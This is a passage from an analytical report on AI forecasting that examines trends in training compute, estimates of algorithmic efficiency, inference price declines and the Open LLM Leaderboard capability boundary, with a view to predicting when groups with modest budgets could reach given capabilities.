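where t is time in years, g is the growth rate and ε is the model's distance from the trend. If the distribution of ε stays the same, the median, the top 2% and every other quantile all rise at rate g. So does the expected maximum, as long as the number of models released each year is constant. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found no clear trend in the shape of this distribution between 2010 and 2024, although individual years differed a good deal.

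The number of notable models with known compute grew by about 18% a year, or tenfold over 14 years. On the bell-curve model used earlier, growth in the pool from 10 to 100 raises the expected best result by about one standard deviation. Judging by the errors in Epoch AI's fit, one standard deviation here is roughly 1.8 orders of magnitude. Spread over 14 years, that multiplies growth by about 1.3 a year, which is enough to explain the difference between growth rates of 4.1 and 5.3 times a year. This is only a rough check, since the real distribution isn't a perfect bell curve.

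Over long periods, changes in which models are counted also have a small effect compared with the growth itself. At 4.1-fold a year, compute rises by 8.6 orders of magnitude in 14 years. If such a change raised the average by half an order of magnitude over that time, the measured rate would rise only to about 4.5-fold a year. If it raised the average by the same amount over two years, the measured rate would nearly double.

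A calculation from Epoch AI's list shows how much the period matters:

| | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 (to 5 September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models with known compute | 14 | 38 | 54 | 22 |
| Median, FLOP | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest released that year, FLOP | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

From 2014 to 2025, median training compute grew 4.0-fold a year, and the compute of the largest run grew 3.7-fold a year. From 2019 to 2025, the rates were 5.7-fold for the median and 4.1-fold for the largest run. Between 2024 and 2025, the compute of the largest run grew 13-fold, while the median grew by about a quarter.

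Frontier and typical models can have the same growth rate but reach a given level of compute years apart. The largest model of 2025 used about 125 times as much compute as the median, which would take three years to reach that level at 5-fold growth a year. A forecaster could therefore estimate the growth rate from either group, but would need to know the gap between them to estimate when compute on that scale will become common. For example, Grok 3 became the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and the median scenario in Epoch AI's 2025 projection has about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

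### "Notable" does not mean typical

Some of the agreement between notable and frontier models comes from the definition of "notable". Under Epoch AI's current criteria, a model is notable if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- it achieved state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognized benchmark;
- it has more than 5,000 citations;
- it has more than a million monthly users;
- it cost more than $1 million to train, or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
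- it was historically significant, or Epoch AI's staff judged it equally notable.

The first condition directly selects record-setting models, although the record may be for a narrow task such as weather forecasting. The cost condition also favors frontier models, because the minimum cost rises with the cost of the most expensive model. When a developer releases a family of models, Epoch AI prefers to include the version that used the most compute. This usually avoids counting one model in several sizes, as happened on the ECI, but makes the sample less typical.

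The definition of a notable model has also changed. The citation threshold was 1,000 in the 2022 and 2024 analyses and is now 5,000. Recent small models have had little time to collect that many citations, whereas an expensive model qualifies immediately, so the newest part of the "all notable models" trend is probably too high.

Many large models don't qualify as notable either. In its 2025 projection, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 were notable. The trend for notable models is therefore weak evidence about the ordinary releases that a small company or a criminal group might download.

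### The latest rate and the missing data

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to the newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026). This estimate is based on the top five models, and Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. For all notable models since 2010, a regression on 428 models gives growth of 4.7-fold a year, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2.

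These rates are better supported for the years up to 2025 than for 2026. In September 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If the largest run had kept growing 5-fold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because developers now publish less about how they train their models.

Compute data was already incomplete in 2023, when 44 of the 70 notable base models had an estimate. But the gaps now include many of the most important models. The list of notable models with known compute, which ends in September 2025, omits GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and every Gemini model after Gemini 1.5 Pro. In November 2026, Epoch AI had compute figures for 38% of the 3,731 models in the whole database.

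Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* rates the available compute figures it labels "confident" as accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. If a growth rate is calculated from the first and last records over six years, a tenfold error in the last one would change a result of 5-fold a year to 3.4-fold or 7.3-fold. The median is less sensitive to an error in any one figure, but it increasingly represents the developers that still publish details, many of which release open-weight models and have smaller budgets.

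Chip sales provide an indirect check on estimates of growth in training compute. Since 2024, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5-fold a year, developers must keep devoting a larger share of the available chips to it, train for longer or use the chips more efficiently. None of these can continue indefinitely, so extending the 5-fold rate for many years also requires assuming that chip production will grow faster.

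## Algorithmic efficiency: estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, and developers have also learned to get more capability from each operation. Researchers measure this gain in efficiency as a saving in compute. At a rate of 3 times a year, a developer can match today's model a year from now with a third of the training compute.

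Published estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3 to about 60 times. The lowest mostly come from averaging over many models, and the highest come from tracking the model trained with the least compute at each level of performance. The methods also differ in how much past progress they attribute to compute and in which reductions in compute they count. If a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, matching it three years later would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the low rate and about 5 × 10²⁰ at the high rate. The second figure is roughly 1/600 of what GPT-3 used, so the high rate is unlikely to last three years.

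### One rate for the whole field

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 a year, and much later work starts from this estimate. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use about 231. All had been tested on how well they predict the next word in a standard text, as measured by the loss, which falls as predictions improve.

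They began with a known formula for how loss depends on the size of a model and its training data:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that parameters and data both become more useful by a fixed percentage each year, so they multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the date. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two efficiency gains multiply. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months.

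Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. A later recalculation with updated data widened the yearly interval to between 1.5 and 64 times, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by a contributor to the original study.

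The formula gives all developers the same efficiency on any given date, so it estimates a single rate for the whole field. According to the essay, this assumption is clearly false because some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. If those laboratories also use more compute, the fit can attribute the effect of better algorithms and data to compute, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the method, argued that the resulting estimate could be too high or too low, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

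The estimate also covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason at length. The data end in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their rate to get a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but warned that no comparison in their data shows a saving even half that large.

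### Six answers from one dataset

The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, which placed 179 models on one capability scale, gives several estimates from the same data. Its main method uses the split described earlier, with a natural logarithm:

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

If an old and a new model have the same capability, the old one must have used exp(Δb / k) times as much compute, where Δb is the rise in b between them. The average k across three Llama families of four models each was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

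This result is very sensitive to k, which enters the calculation twice. A smaller k means that compute explains less of past progress, which leaves more for b. It also means that matching a given rise in b would take more compute. Both effects appear in one formula, where 0.55 is the yearly rise of the frontier and G is the yearly growth in the frontier models' compute:

annual saving = exp(0.55 / k) / G

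Setting G to about 4.5 makes this agree with the main estimate. The saving is then about 3.5 times a year with the Llama 2 family's k of 0.20, and about 22 times a year with Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. Ho and colleagues' own fits give 4 and 20, and the confidence intervals for the three families together run from 1 to 50. They couldn't explain why k was so low for Llama 3.1.

They also tried other ways of estimating k and of choosing models:

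| Method | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from all models, then b for the most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models, then b for the most efficient models | 3.5× | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| k from Llama families, then b for the most capable models | 6× | 1 to 50 |
| k from Llama families, then b for the most efficient models | 9× | 3 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× (median) | 2 to 400 |
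| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7 to 40 |

Using the "most efficient" models, those with the highest b so far, instead of the most capable ones raises the estimate by a third to a half. Changing how k is estimated has a larger effect. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted through all models attributes some of the effect of better algorithms to compute, and gives a k of 0.22. A regression that includes the release date attributes much of that effect to time instead, and its results imply a k of about 0.12.

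More models of the usual kind would have the same problem. Developers would help more by training the same recipe at many different sizes and publishing the results.

### The least compute yet used for each score

A December 2025 analysis on the forum LessWrong avoids k. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released since March 2023. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), it tracks the least compute that any model had used so far to reach that level, then fits a line to the logarithm of that compute over time. Each series is a frontier of minimum compute, so it can fall or stay flat but never rise.

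This measures the catch-up rate directly. The slopes for the 12 score levels with enough data range from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, with a median of 16. Their weighted geometric mean, which excludes levels of 50 and above, is 57.

One score level, 45, accounts for much of the gap between the two summaries. The compute needed to reach it fell by 4.5 orders of magnitude a year, and this level supplies about 30% of the weighted total. Leaving it out lowers the mean from 57 to about 25. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, which is too large a drop to attribute to a week of algorithmic progress.

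Taking the minimum also favors models whose compute was underestimated. Suppose that nine out of ten of Epoch AI's "likely" estimates fall within their stated factor of 10, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. One standard deviation is then about 0.6 orders of magnitude. If ten equally efficient models reach the same score, the lowest compute estimate will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too low (see the earlier table of expected maxima), which is a factor of almost 9. If only one model had reached that score a year before, the method would show a ninefold gain even though efficiency had not improved. For "confident" estimates, accurate to within a factor of 3, the false gain would be almost threefold.

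Early versions of the analysis gave rates of around 200 times a year because two small models had compute figures in Epoch AI's database that the author later judged wrong. Overestimates of compute do less harm than underestimates, since a model whose figure is too high affects the line only if it was the first to reach its level.

The starting points can be misleading too. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, but weaker models trained with less compute had almost certainly passed the lower scores before it. The data leaves those models out because they lack a score or a compute estimate. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts from a model that was far larger than necessary, and falls too steeply.

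Ho and colleagues had used almost the same method for their direct comparison, but put it in an appendix because they thought it was less reliable than their main method. The LessWrong author objected that the main method uses only 12 models to find k. Both criticisms are fair. The direct method uses more models overall, but each line depends on only a handful of them, chosen because they are extreme.

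### Grok 3, Llama 3.1 and a forecast for September 2026

One commenter argued that two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, drove the results. Their developers were widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so later models could easily match them with less. The commenter proposed measuring the rate of catching up with such models separately from the rate for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

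The author reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the mean fell a lot for removing two models, and preferred the median. The commenter still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Both agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up.

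The author also forecast the least compute that any model would have used to reach 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The author's overall best guess was that the compute needed for a given score would fall 20-fold in a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. That implies about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and probably between 1.9 × 10²² and 1.9 × 10²⁴. The commenter predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold reduction, so the two disagreed less than their argument suggested.

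The forecast can't be scored exactly because the index seems to have changed its scale. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, August 2026) reports a score of only 53 for the much newer DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The ECI offers a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives that model a score of 144, and its table from the summer of 2026 gives the same score to Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released on 25 February. Qwen 3.5 Flash uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each word. The table has no compute figure for it, but the LessWrong analysis put an earlier Alibaba model of similar design at 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If Qwen 3.5 Flash used the same amount, the compute needed to score 144 fell about 5-fold in five months.

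On that assumption, the result is inside the author's interval but about four times the central forecast. Alibaba would have had to use 2.4 times as much compute for the result to fall outside the interval. Epoch AI tests few small models, so a model trained with even less compute may have reached 144 by September. The forecast therefore probably came true, but its interval was too wide for this to be much evidence of whether the rate is closer to 5 or to 20 times a year. Annualising the five-month change would give about 50 times a year, but measured over the full year the same saving is 5 times, unless a model that needed less compute appeared.

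### Savings that grow with scale

All these methods assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped, so all the innovations together reduced compute 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold reduction found by multiplying their separate savings.

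The largest saving came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer. This saving grew with the size of the training run. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the budget of a typical notable model in 2023, and split the total saving since 2012 into three parts:

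- 352-fold from moving to the Transformer
- 3.7-fold from the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which balances model size and training data better
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

Multiplied together, these give a total efficiency gain of roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. The first two parts depend on the size of the run and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold.

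Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new ideas. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is proportional to C^γ, where C is training compute, Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply a γ of about 0.35. The advantage then grows about 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, an unchanged Transformer design appears to become 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM.

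The choice of reference model can reduce measured progress to zero. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues treat its saving over an ordinary Transformer as a constant factor of 2. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore improves by 0% a year when measured against the Transformer, but by 63% a year against the LSTM.

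*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an analysis from October 2026, converts the remaining 2.6-fold saving to growth of about 9% a year and uses it as one of four estimates of efficiency progress. On this evidence, the new architectures and training methods that Gundlach and colleagues studied would have helped little if compute had stopped growing in 2012.

The biggest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, though, and the extrapolation from them covers roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. A small error in the measured slopes would greatly change the estimate of 352. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which may have mattered more than the algorithms.

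Epoch AI's essay argues for the importance of data by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At a rate of 10 times a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, and the two designs look too similar to explain such a gain. In September 2026, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested modelling and data separately. It compared modelling advances between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 with advances in data between the web text of 2019, about 9 billion words and word pieces, and the much larger and better-filtered collections of 2025. Taken at face value, the result implies that most of the progress came from data, although Patel and Han call that reading naive.

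The source of the efficiency gains matters for forecasting misuse. If they come mainly from architectures that help only at large scale, a group with a small budget benefits little. Better data can help a small model directly, which may be why the LessWrong analysis found such fast gains among small models.

### What it costs to run a model

Prices offer a separate check, because they don't require an estimate of training compute. In their study of benchmark prices, Gundlach and colleagues fitted this equation to data from April 2024 to November 2025:

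ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · year

The price is the cost of running a whole benchmark. At a fixed score, it falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) each year. One run of the regression includes all models, and another includes only those that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Annual fall in price at a fixed score | Price-performance frontier | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, all licences | 5.3× | 3.8× |
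| GPQA-Diamond, open-weight only | 4.6× | 1.2× |
| Competition mathematics, all licences | 11.7× | 7.0× |
| Competition mathematics, open-weight only | 4.7× | 2.7× |

The choice between best and typical results matters most for open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond. The best deals became 4.6 times cheaper a year, but the interval for open-weight models in general was 0.6 to 2.4, which includes the possibility that prices didn't fall. A forecaster using the general estimate would conclude that cheap access was hardly spreading, even though anyone willing to switch models could have had it.

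To isolate algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues used prices at the open-weight frontier, where competition leaves sellers little room for a markup. Those prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Hardware for a given level of performance becomes about 30% cheaper each year, which is a factor of 1.43, so they divided 4.6 by 1.43 and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3.2 a year.

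*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that this is close to the rate in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2024 study measured the compute needed to train a model and the price study measured the cost of using one. Developers can lower that cost by training a smaller model for longer, which doesn't reduce the training compute.

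How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and by a factor of 1.7 in the lowest. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it used the price per token (a word or piece of a word). Reasoning models can be cheap per token and still expensive overall because they generate so many tokens before answering.

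Over the same period, the cost of running the record-setting model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A new capability may therefore be too expensive for most users at first and then quickly become affordable, so a single price trend would describe neither stage well.

### Why catch-up is faster than the frontier

Unlike the catch-up rate, frontier efficiency describes how much the leading laboratory gains from better methods with fixed compute. It is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well older methods would have performed with an amount of compute that nobody tried.

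The high catch-up estimates cannot be frontier rates. On Ho and colleagues' scale, with the average k of 0.168, a saving of 57 times a year would add 0.68 units of capability a year through algorithms alone. The frontier rose by only 0.55 units a year, and part of that came from growth in compute. Even with the lowest k, 0.12, algorithms and compute together would have added almost 0.7 units a year. A saving of 16 times a year is also too high with the average k, though it would fit with the lowest.

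One reason for the difference is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI's essay, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. That apparent saving of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also doesn't help the leading laboratory advance in the same way, because it has no stronger model to copy.

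Whether to count distilled models therefore depends on the question. Distillation is a real saving for a group that is trying to match an existing model and has access to its outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, and including them changed it only from 6 to about 5 times a year. That is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often don't disclose it.

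Advances in post-training can also raise the measured rate. On some benchmarks, early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from about 10 times more pre-training compute. A one-off gain of this size within a two-year period multiplies the annual rate by about 3.2, which would raise a steady 5 times a year to 16. Projecting 16 times a year forward would assume another such gain every two years. The compute figures also mostly exclude post-training, so a model that relied heavily on it would look more efficient than it was.

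Reasoning models also shift compute from training to use. The LessWrong analysis compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with about an eleventh of the training compute. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's benchmarks, against 8.5 million for the older model, at an estimated cost of $38 instead of $3.40. The author thought this mattered little for catastrophic misuse, because running a model usually costs little compared with what many attackers can spend. He or she cited a paper in which language models developed cybersecurity exploits for about $24 per success. This argument is reasonable for a single exploit, but less so for an operation that has to run thousands of agents for weeks.

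Taking all training compute into account, the Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The effect of such a range on a forecast is easy to calculate. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a group can afford 10²⁴. Compute needs must then fall 500-fold:

| Saving per year | Time until the group can train such a model |
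|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years |
| 6× | 3.5 years |
| 10× | 2.7 years |
| 16× | 2.2 years |
| 57× | 1.5 years |

The 3-times rate makes the wait look too long because it leaves out post-training and distillation, which such a group would use. The highest rate is a poor central estimate, but a government that wants to be ready early could reasonably plan for about two years. All five dates assume that the group's budget stays the same. If it doubled every year, the wait would be about three and a half years even at the slowest rate.

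## The Open LLM Leaderboard: the best attainable score at a fixed compute budget

The group in that example had a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP. A catch-up rate can be used to predict when that budget will be enough for a given capability, but a forecaster may also want to know the best score attainable with it now. The average score of models trained with that much compute underestimates this, and the highest score may partly reflect luck or leaked test questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the score that only 2% of models with similar compute exceed. On four of six benchmarks, this score barely changed between mid-2024 and early 2025, but on hard mathematics it kept rising.

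### The models and the tests

Zhang and colleagues took about 5,000 of their results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which was run until March 2025 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face tested all the submitted models with the same questions and settings. This avoids the mismatched comparisons common in research papers, but developers could still submit only their best versions. Zhang and colleagues then tested about 2,400 more open-weight models that were released between April 2024 and March 2026.

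Most of the models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of a few base models (models that have only been pre-trained). Meta's Llama 3 8B alone is the base of 633 entries.

Hugging Face used six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems from a collection of school mathematics competitions | Written |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions, such as including a given keyword | Written |
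| BBH | 23 types of puzzle and language question | Multiple choice |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Multiple choice |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries and other problems about 1,000 words long | Multiple choice |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge questions from many fields | Multiple choice, usually with ten options |

### Fitting a curve near the top

For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues relate a model's score y to z, the base-10 logarithm of the compute used to pre-train its base model. They fit an S-shaped curve, which they call a capability boundary:

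q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)

σ is again the logistic function. The curve rises from y₀ towards y₀ + L, and β controls how steeply. The fit restricts β to non-negative values, so the curve can never fall as compute grows.

Ordinary regression would put the curve through the middle of the scores. Quantile regression moves it towards the top by penalizing errors unequally, using a formula called the pinball loss:

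- a model above the curve adds 0.98 × (y − q) to the total error;
- a model below the curve adds 0.02 × (q − y).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models with the same compute are above the curve. Raising the curve by one point, without passing any model, removes 50 × 0.98 = 49 from the total error and adds 950 × 0.02 = 19, so the fitting program raises it. Once only 20 models are above the curve, the reduction and the increase are both 19.6, and the program stops with the curve at the 98th percentile.

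Zhang and colleagues slightly smooth this loss, so models just below the curve count as partly above it, which pushes the curve up a little. In the data they released, only about 0.6% of models are above the fitted curves, so "98th percentile" slightly understates how high the curves are.

They didn't use the maximum partly because it rises with the number of models compared, and some base models have far more fine-tuned versions than others. The leaderboard data for the first quarter of 2025 include 197 models built on Llama 3 8B and 10 built on Llama 2 70B. If both groups had the same bell-curve distribution of scores, the best of the 197 would still beat the best of the 10 by about 1.2 standard deviations on average.

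The maximum is also sensitive to outliers. Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion parameters, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, but the name suggests that its developer trained it for the benchmarks. The highest BBH score in a copy of the leaderboard's table on Hugging Face is also 83%, so the frontier envelope for BBH probably ends with this model.

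A high quantile still depends on few models. The main base models account for 436 entries in the earliest period, so the top 2% is about nine entries.

### Testing earlier curves on later models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves still held for later models. They divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others each covering one of the next three quarters. They fitted a curve to each period except the last and tested it on the models from the following period. The coverage error is the share of later models at or below the earlier curve, minus the intended 98%. An error of −3 points means that 5% of later models scored above the curve.

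On BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, the error stayed within 2 points in either direction, which means that no more than 4% of later models beat the earlier curve. The upper limit is uninformative, because at most 100% of models can be at or below the curve, however much too high it is. In the released data, only 0.4 to 0.8% of later models beat the curve on these four benchmarks, compared with 4.8% on MATH Level 5 and 2.6% on IFEval. The MATH Level 5 curve was too low in all three comparisons, whereas most of the excess on IFEval came from the first.

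Compute helped to predict later scores. A flat line, which gives the same score at every compute budget, had an average coverage error of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks. The S-curve averaged 2.2 points, and a more flexible curve did slightly worse, at 2.4.

The 2,400 newly tested models allow a longer check. Curves fitted to the leaderboard mostly stayed above the best new scores. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, where the boundary rose mostly among models with the most compute. However, the new models include fewer new recipes than their number suggests. In a breakdown of 1,346 of them by base model, only 171 are listed under Qwen3, Gemma 3 or SmolLM3, three families released in 2025.

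At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve fitted to all periods together gives an attainable score of 54% on MATH Level 5, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 83% on IFEval. The same kind of curve fitted to the median gives 21%, 41% and 54%. A forecaster who used the median would therefore underestimate what a competent group could do with this budget, especially in mathematics.

The 54% figure was soon out of date. In a separate analysis that included newer models, Zhang and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, they estimated an attainable score of 94% on MATH Level 5 at the end of the data, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 54% and 94% figures describe roughly similar compute budgets.

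### Larger budgets or better recipes

If the curve for a benchmark doesn't move, the best score can rise only when a developer trains with more compute. A rising frontier on the four stable benchmarks over this period could reflect larger budgets more than better training recipes. In mathematics, budgets grew and the score attainable with a given budget also rose.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) analyzed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and attributed 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Training recipes mattered much more away from the frontier. Even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

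The stable curves are weaker evidence against better recipes than they appear, because successive periods contain many models built on the same base models. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B in 2025 instead of 2024 doesn't change how it was pre-trained, and fine-tuning usually adds little general knowledge. A curve based on such models could therefore stay flat on knowledge tests even while developers were finding better ways to pre-train.

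A quarter is also a short time for algorithmic progress to raise the curve. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to the attainable score. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the lowest of the common estimates, the curve should rise by about 1.2 points a quarter. The coverage test could easily miss a rise that small, particularly if the curves start slightly too high. Even a 16-fold yearly improvement would add only 3 points a quarter.

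The test format may also matter. All four stable benchmarks are multiple choice, and the leaderboard's software scored them by checking which option the model assigned the highest probability. Models therefore could not use the skill that developers improved most in this period, working through a problem before answering. MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks whose curves rose, both require written answers.

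When answers are written out, a model can solve a problem and still lose the point for formatting. Hugging Face announced in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) that it had rescored all 3,751 submitted models with a better answer checker. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average mathematics score rose by 4.66 points. Rescoring every model doesn't in itself create a trend, but comparing old scores with new ones would. If any format requirements remain, better formatting could also look like better mathematics.

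### Why base models are a poor guide

A base model trained with more compute often scores lower than one trained with less, because better data and methods can outweigh a moderate difference in compute. The best scores after fine-tuning rise with compute much more consistently, partly because they are chosen from near the top of many attempts, whereas each base model is a single attempt.

The gain from fine-tuning depends on the task. Base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. A low score from a base model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. If a dangerous skill responds to fine-tuning more like mathematics than like factual recall, someone else's fine-tuning could reveal much more of it.

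Fine-tuning can also lower scores. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reported that chat versions sometimes scored considerably lower than their base models in mathematics, apparently because they had become too wordy. Evaluators who test only the official chat version could miss an ability that a different fine-tune would show.

### Where the boundary can mislead

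Like most of the catch-up estimates, the compute axis leaves out post-training compute and the compute used for any larger model in distillation. Part of the rise in mathematics scores may therefore come from more reinforcement learning compute rather than better recipes.

Evidence on closed models is thin because developers have published compute figures for few of them. Among the models with published figures, Zhang and colleagues found that GPQA scores rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics competition did not. The open-model curves may therefore be a poor guide to the leading laboratories' models on some tasks.

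A flat boundary can also mean that a benchmark has stopped being useful. On the first version of the leaderboard, scores on all the benchmarks had levelled off by the third of four periods, and on all but one, more compute then brought little or no gain. Hugging Face replaced those benchmarks because they had become too easy for models and some fine-tuning datasets included test material. A forecaster who relied on the flat curves alone would have thought progress had stopped.

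Using a high quantile protects against one contaminated model, but if dozens of developers fine-tune on the same leaked questions, the 98th percentile rises too. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that when copies of the MATH test were added to models' training data, the gains came from memorization and did not carry over to altered versions of the questions.

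Zhang and colleagues looked for such inflation by comparing 90 models' scores on AIME 2025, held that February, with their scores on MATH-500, an older set of 500 problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). All 90 models came out after MATH-500, so this comparison can't rule out leaks of the older questions.

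Models can also benefit from practicing on similar questions, even if they have never seen the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes giving every model some training on the task before comparing them, to reduce the advantage of prior practice.

### Using the boundary to forecast dangerous capabilities

The boundary is most useful for estimating what a competent group with a known budget could achieve. It can also show that a recipe has changed. If 100 new models appear and the curve is accurate, about two should beat it. If the models were independent, seven or more would beat it by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Many share a base model, so false alarms would be more common, but a cluster of high scores from several different bases would be a good reason to refit the curve.

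Researchers can keep the curve current without testing every model. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to choose which models to test, and it recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full testing budget, or 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

The boundary is a poor predictor of when a capability will first appear. A new recipe changes it only after several models have used that recipe, and one exceptional model may not move it at all. If that model had learned to break into well-defended networks, the 98th percentile would filter out the result that mattered. A forecaster would still need to check whether each outlier is a contaminated model or a real advance. They would also have to rebuild the curves with suitable tests, because none of the six benchmarks directly measures hacking or other dangerous skills.

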